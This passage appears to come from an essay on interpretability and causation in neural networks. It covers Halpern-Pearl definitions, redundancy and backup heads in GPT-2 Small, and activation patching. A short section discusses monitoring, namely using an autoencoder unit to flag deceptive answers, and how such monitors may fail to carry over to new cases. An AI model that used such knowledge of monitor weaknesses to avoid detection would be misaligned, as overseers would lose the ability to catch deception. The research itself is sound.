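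The experiments that interfered with the representations are more informative. When the researchers prevented Claude from using them, it could still hold an ordinary conversation but lost more demanding abilities. This is evidence that the model needs the representations for some tasks but not others. However, this evidence concerns the whole set of representations, which could be necessary even if individual representations change roles from task to task.

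The researchers also report that once the representation of France is active, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. If the same representation serves all three purposes, replacing it with the one for Japan should change the answers to Tokyo, the yen and Asia. If Claude used a separate representation for each question, it could still answer all three correctly in ordinary use, but replacing one representation would change only one answer.

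### How much stability a claim needs

A claim about one output can be true without any stability, but a general claim needs as much stability as its wording implies. "This vector makes the model more agreeable on average" can be true even if the vector backfires on a third of prompts, while "this vector makes the model more agreeable" suggests that it rarely backfires. Since stability comes in degrees, as Woodward says, researchers can report how often a vector backfires along with its average effect. A vector that backfires on 3% of prompts may be good enough for adjusting a chatbot's tone, but one that backfires on 50% is of little use.

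Which kinds of instability matter depends on how a representation is used. Suppose a company uses one unit of an autoencoder to flag deceptive answers. A new seed would have produced different units, but the company can keep using the autoencoder it has. For the flag to remain useful, the unit must still respond to deception in other languages, in unfamiliar situations and after further training of the model.

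Monitoring is demanding because the cases of most interest often differ from those the researchers tested. A monitor for GPT-2 based on the "second item in a parallel pair" signal would identify Kelly as the recipient of the basketball but would not help with Justin's snack. A monitor that tracked the name copied by the head in layer 9 should work for both.

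## Which cause was at work when several would have sufficed

A monitor that tracks the name-copying head in layer 9 of GPT-2 Small could still be wrong about why the model gave a particular answer, because other heads can also supply the name. Ramsey and colleagues thought that such questions, like which of his beliefs Inspector Clouseau relied on, had no answer in a distributed network.

### Two networks that behave alike

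Two small networks show what could settle such a question. Each has an input x, two hidden units that are either on (1) or off (0), and an output that is 1 if at least one of the units is on. In the OR network, both units copy the input:

h1 = x, h2 = x, output = h1 OR h2.

In the backup network, h2 switches on only if h1 fails to:

h1 = x, h2 = x AND NOT h1, output = h1 OR h2.

Both networks output 1 when x is 1 and 0 when x is 0, so nobody could tell them apart by their behaviour. When x is 1, interventions have these results:

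| Intervention | Output of the OR network | Output of the backup network |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off h1 | 1 | 1 |
| Turn off h2 | 1 | 1 |
| Turn off both | 0 | 0 |
| Turn off h1 and hold h2 at the value it had | 1 | 0 |

Only the last test distinguishes the two networks. In the OR network, h2 was on all along and still produces the output. Philosophers call this overdetermination, where several causes operate at once and each would have been enough. In the backup network, h2 was off because h1 was on, which is called preemption.

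The total effect of h1 in the backup network is therefore zero, while its direct effect, with h2 held at 0, is the whole output. An engineer who wants to stop the output needs the total effect, which shows that removing h1 would not stop it, while someone who wants to know what produced the output needs the direct effect.

### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Lawyers often use a "but-for" test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. Neither h1 nor h2 passes this test in either network. In 2001, Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of actual cause, meaning the cause of a particular event, that was intended to handle such cases. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) compares three versions of it. All three require that the cause and the effect both occurred, that the effect would not have occurred without the cause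 under some permitted setting of the other variables, and that no part of the cause is superfluous.

The versions differ in which settings they permit. The original version allows other variables to take values they did not actually have, provided that the cause would still produce the effect under those values. The updated 2005 version also requires the cause to produce the effect if we make only some of those changes. Halpern's modified version allows us only to hold variables at their actual values.

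All three versions count h1 as a cause in the backup network, because freezing h2 at its actual value of 0 makes the output depend on h1. Their results differ for the OR network. The original and updated versions count each unit as a cause, because they allow us to set the other to 0. The modified version doesn't allow this, because the other unit was actually on. It counts only the pair as a cause, and each unit as part of that cause.

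The original and updated versions give different results for a story about a prisoner. He dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own gun. A loads B's gun but B does not shoot, and C loads and shoots his own. Under the original version, A's loading the gun is a cause of death, because it would have mattered if B had shot and C had not. Under the updated version it is not a cause, because if we remove C's shot but leave B as he was, the prisoner lives even though A loaded the gun. It is not a cause under the modified version either.

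Real networks more often resemble another of Halpern's examples, in which two companies dump 100 and 60 kilograms of pollutant into a river and the fish die. If killing the fish takes 120 kilograms, each company passes the but-for test. If it takes 50, the case is like the OR network. If it takes 80, only the larger polluter is a cause under the modified version. Under the older versions, the smaller one is also a cause if the larger could have dumped some amount between 21 and 79 kilograms. Activations can usually take intermediate values, so under the older versions almost any head that adds to a model's preference for an answer could be a cause of that preference.

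Philosophers have not settled on one of these versions. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes later work by Sander Beckers, who defines a cause as a necessary element of a set of conditions that is sufficient for the effect. In *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017), Dyrkolbotn argues that the two main Halpern-Pearl theories violate a principle that follows from the ordinary meanings of overdetermination and preemption.

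### Which variables to include

Even a single version of the Halpern-Pearl definition of causation can classify the same events differently depending on which variables we use to describe them. In Halpern's example, lightning strikes a forest and someone drops a match, and either would have been enough to start the fire. Under the modified version of the definition, the lightning is only part of a cause. If we add variables that record whether the fire started from the lightning alone, the match alone or both, the lightning becomes a cause by itself.

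A neural network has to build OR out of simpler operations, so the same issue arises there. One way is

output = h1 + ReLU(h2 − h1).

When both units are on, the ReLU unit is 0. If we freeze it there and turn off h1, the output falls to 0, so h1 is a cause. Turning off h2 changes nothing whatever we freeze, so h2 is not a cause. Another way to build OR is

output = ReLU(h1 + h2) − ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1).

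Here the ReLU units have the values 2 and 1. If we hold the second at 1 and turn off h1, the first falls to 1 and the output is 1 − 1 = 0. The same happens if we turn off h2 instead, so h1 and h2 are each a cause by themselves.

Halpern thinks this dependence is a strength of his definition, because the variables we include show which details we care about. Researchers studying a network have less freedom than someone describing a fire, since the ReLU units exist whether or not anyone cares about them, and a description that omits them is incomplete. But they must still choose whether to treat neurons, heads or directions as the variables.

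### What counts as a normal state

The verdict on the last network also depends on a state that no input can produce. The ReLU units should be 1 and 0 with one unit on, and 2 and 1 with both on, but freezing one ReLU unit produced 1 and 1. Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock proposed excluding such tests by considering only situations at least as normal as the actual one.

One reason they added this rule applies directly to the backup network. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee. An assassin then adds poison only because the antidote is there, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. The victim survives. Let h1 be 1 if there is an antidote and h2 be 1 if there is no poison. The victim survives if h1 or h2 is 1, and h2 is 1 only if h1 is 0. These are the backup network's equations when x is 1, so all three versions of the definition count the antidote as a cause of survival.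 This seems wrong, since the antidote only neutralised a threat it had caused.

The same equations describe the network and the coffee example, so they cannot explain why we want to say that h1 caused the network's output but not that the antidote saved the victim. Halpern explains the difference by arguing that an assassin would be acting abnormally by poisoning the coffee when it contains no antidote, so we should ignore that possibility.

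It is unclear what the corresponding rule should be for a network. If a normal state is one that some input produces, the test that identified h1 as the cause is abnormal, because h1 and h2 are never both off when x is 1. But the output depends only on h1 and h2, which are both off whenever x is 0. So the test state is abnormal for the whole network but normal for the part that computes the output.

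### What changing one component at a time misses

Interpretability researchers seldom use a formal definition of actual cause. They usually change one component and see whether the output changes. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that this method biases their findings because it systematically misses redundant causes.

The redundancy need not be exact. Suppose either of two neurons alone raises a later unit from 0 to 0.9, and both together raise it to 1. Removing one lowers the unit by only 0.1, while removing both lowers it by 1. A researcher who keeps components with an effect of at least 0.2 would discard both. Mueller thinks it would be a mistake to accept a few such omissions for the sake of a quick search, since networks may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and the search would miss those kinds.

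If the search permanently removes components as it goes, the result depends on the order in which it tests them. In the OR network, a search that starts with h1 deletes it because removing it makes no difference. h2 is then essential, so the search keeps it. Starting with h2 gives the opposite result. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that choices of this kind explain why their repeated searches found different circuits for the same copying task.

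Mueller says that in cases of preemption, ordinary ablation would find the active cause and miss only the backup. This is true if the backup is imperfect or the experimenter measures the direct effect. But in the backup network, turning off h1 leaves the output at 1, so ordinary ablation misses both units.

Mueller recommends activating components that are off as well as ablating those that are on. When x is 0, switching on either unit in either small network changes the output to 1. This shows that the unit can produce an output of 1, but not that it did so when x was 1.

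Mueller's other concern is that dependence does not always carry through a chain of causes. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder and the survival depended on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, a component may help to build an important internal state but have little effect on the final output. An earlier circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70M contained a feature for "the next item", with nothing leading into it. When Mueller measured effects on that feature instead of on the output, he found features for particular numbers, which fed into features for lists of numbers and then for increasing sequences. Including every such local cause would make the circuit too large to understand, so he recommends keeping only some of them.

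### Backup heads

The best-known example of redundancy in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), the first detailed study of how GPT-2 Small works out who receives something in a sentence. The researchers identified three "name mover" heads that attend to the recipient's name and copy it to the output. To check for others, they removed all three at once, replacing their outputs with averages from sentences about three unrelated people. The model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one, normally 3.56 on average, fell by only 5%.

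After the removal, Wang and colleagues looked for the heads with the largest direct effects and called the top eight backup name movers. Before the removal, four of these had behaved much like name movers, two had copied both names equally, and two had mainly copied the giver's name. The researchers thought that training was unlikely to produce perfectly redundant parts, but that heads with different functions elsewhere might overlap on one narrow task.

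The discovery led them to propose a test of completeness, based on a model that combines two identical circuits with an OR. Either circuit alone performs as well as the whole model, so good performance does not show that a researcher has found both. Removing the same components from the proposed circuit and the full model can reveal a missing circuit, because the full model keeps working after the proposed circuit fails. Their circuit of 26 heads passed this test when they removed random sets or whole groups of heads. But when they searched for the most damaging combinations, the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the normal score.

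In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) measured how much each of these heads contributed before and after they removed the name movers. They used activations from a different prompt instead of averages. The table shows how much the score falls when a head is removed, so a negative number means the head worked against the right answer.

| Head | With the name movers intact | With the name movers removed |
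|---|---|---|
| Layer 10, head 2 (backup) | +0.05 | +0.31 |
| Layer 11, head 2 (backup) | −0.36 | +0.24 |
| Layer 10, head 7 (negative name mover) | −1.25 | +0.27 |

Head 2 in layer 10 is close to the backup network's h2, since it did little until the name movers were removed. But three of the four backups that resemble name movers already contributed about as much before the removal as after it.

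The largest change in the table is in a negative name mover, a head that lowers the score of the name it attends to. Wang and colleagues did not class it as a backup. When the name movers were removed, its contribution changed by 0.27 + 1.25 = 1.52. By the same arithmetic, the effect of removing the name movers would be 1.52 larger if this head were already absent. Much of the apparent compensation therefore came from a head that stopped lowering the answer's score, rather than from a backup taking over.

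### Compensation in other models

Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads resulted from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in language models trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation. When they ablated one attention layer, another made up for some of the loss.

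They also found that late MLP layers lower the score of whichever word currently scores highest. This alone could look like repair. Suppose the earlier layers give a word a score of 6 and a late layer subtracts half, leaving 3. If we remove a component that contributed 2, the earlier layers give 4 and the late layer subtracts 2, leaving 2. The final score has fallen by only 1 instead of 2, although no other component has taken over what the missing component did.

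Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that models of various families and sizes compensate when a single attention head is removed. The compensation was usually incomplete and varied from prompt to prompt, sometimes exceeding the loss. They traced part of it to neurons that normally cancel some of the head's output and cancel less once the head is gone.

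Another part came from the normalisation step before the output, which divides the activations by their overall size. Suppose the activations are (6, 8), where the first number favours the right answer. Their size is 10, so the right answer gets 0.6. Removing a head that contributed 3 to the first number leaves (3, 8), with a size of 8.54. The right answer now gets 0.35, but it would get 0.30 if the size had stayed at 10.

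Mueller classifies backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption. That term fits a head that is idle until another fails, but not a change of scale or a layer that subtracts less. In 2024 he knew of no confirmed case of the OR network's kind of redundancy in a large language model. Causes in a network usually add together, so each has some measurable effect.

### Interaction effects in patching

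Researchers can look for hidden causes by patching in both directions. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) calls these noising and denoising. Noising puts a component's activation from a corrupted prompt into a run on the clean prompt, and so tests whether the component is necessary. Denoising puts its clean activation into a run on the corrupted prompt, and so tests whether it is sufficient. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the two results differ by an interaction effect:

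interaction = noising effect − denoising effect.

In the OR network, let the clean input be 1 and the corrupted input 0. Noising h1 has no effect, while denoising it changes the output from 0 to 1, so the interaction is 0 − 1 = −1. If the output instead required both units, noising h1 would have an effect of 1 and denoising it would have none, so the interaction would be +1. A negative interaction means that the rest of the network makes the component less important, and a positive interaction means that the component depends on the rest.

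The backup network also gives −1 for h1, so this score cannot distinguish overdetermination from preemption. Denoising h2 can, because it restores the output in the OR network but changes nothing in the backup network, where h2 is off in both the clean and corrupted runs.

In GPT-2 Small, the interaction can hide most of a head's effect. Denoising one name mover, head 9 in layer 9, raised the score by 2.575, the largest increase for any of the model's 144 heads. Noising it lowered the score by only 0.294, which ranked it twelfth. The four backups that resemble name movers ranked between 4th and 12th by denoising but between 15th and 128th by noising. Most researchers use noising, so they would probably overlook some of these heads.

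Switching to denoising would create a different problem. Nine heads that detect the repeated name, or help detect it, all ranked in the top 26 by noising, but only one of them ranked that high by denoising. Other heads have to use the information these heads supply, so restoring one of them in an otherwise corrupted run has almost no effect.

Heads outside a circuit can also worsen the damage from ablating it, rather than repair it. Ablating the circuit's 26 heads lowered the score by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads helped the model when the circuit was intact but pushed it towards the wrong name when the circuit was ablated.

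The size of these effects depends on the corrupted prompt, and choosing one amounts to choosing which features of the situation to treat as normal. The noising and denoising rankings of GPT-2 Small's heads had a correlation of 0.509 when the corrupted prompt contained three unrelated names, and 0.919 when it only swapped the two original names. The swapped prompt still contains a repeated name, so the heads that detect repetition contribute less to the difference between the two runs, and all four induction heads would drop out of the top 26.

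### How much full access settles

Someone who could observe only the two small networks' behaviour could not tell which unit produced the output. An experimenter with full access can see whether h2 was on, and can keep it in that state while removing h1. The versions of the Halpern-Pearl definition disagree about whether each unit in the OR network is a cause or part of one, but they agree about every result in the table of interventions. To that extent the charge by Ramsey and colleagues fails, because there is a fact about what each unit was doing, even if philosophers describe it differently. Everyday psychology also allows "both" as an answer in Clouseau's case.

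The answer is harder to obtain in a real model. Halpern proves that, under his modified definition, deciding whether a single variable is an actual cause is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. An experimenter testing one head in a model with 143 others could freeze any of about 10⁴³ sets of them. Freezing some components can also lead later ones to compensate. Liu and Chen warn of this in their own method, which restricts units to their natural ranges. Vaidyanathan and colleagues think that only an exhaustive search is guaranteed to account for all interactions, though measuring some of them can suggest where to look.

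A head's contribution also has no single value, because it depends on what the rest of the model is processing. Head 9 in layer 9 contributed 2.575 when the rest was processing the corrupted prompt and 0.294 when it was processing the clean one. Both figures are facts about the model, and a researcher who states the variables, the baseline and what stayed fixed can say which one answers the question.

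These experiments concern heads that copy a name from the prompt, whereas Ramsey and colleagues wrote about beliefs stored in the weights. To ask Clouseau's question of a language model, an experimenter would need two stored facts that each support the same conclusion, each acting through its own internal state. The experimenter could then remove one state while holding the other at its original value. If the two facts had no separate effects on the activations, this test would be impossible, and the charge would still apply to that pair of facts.
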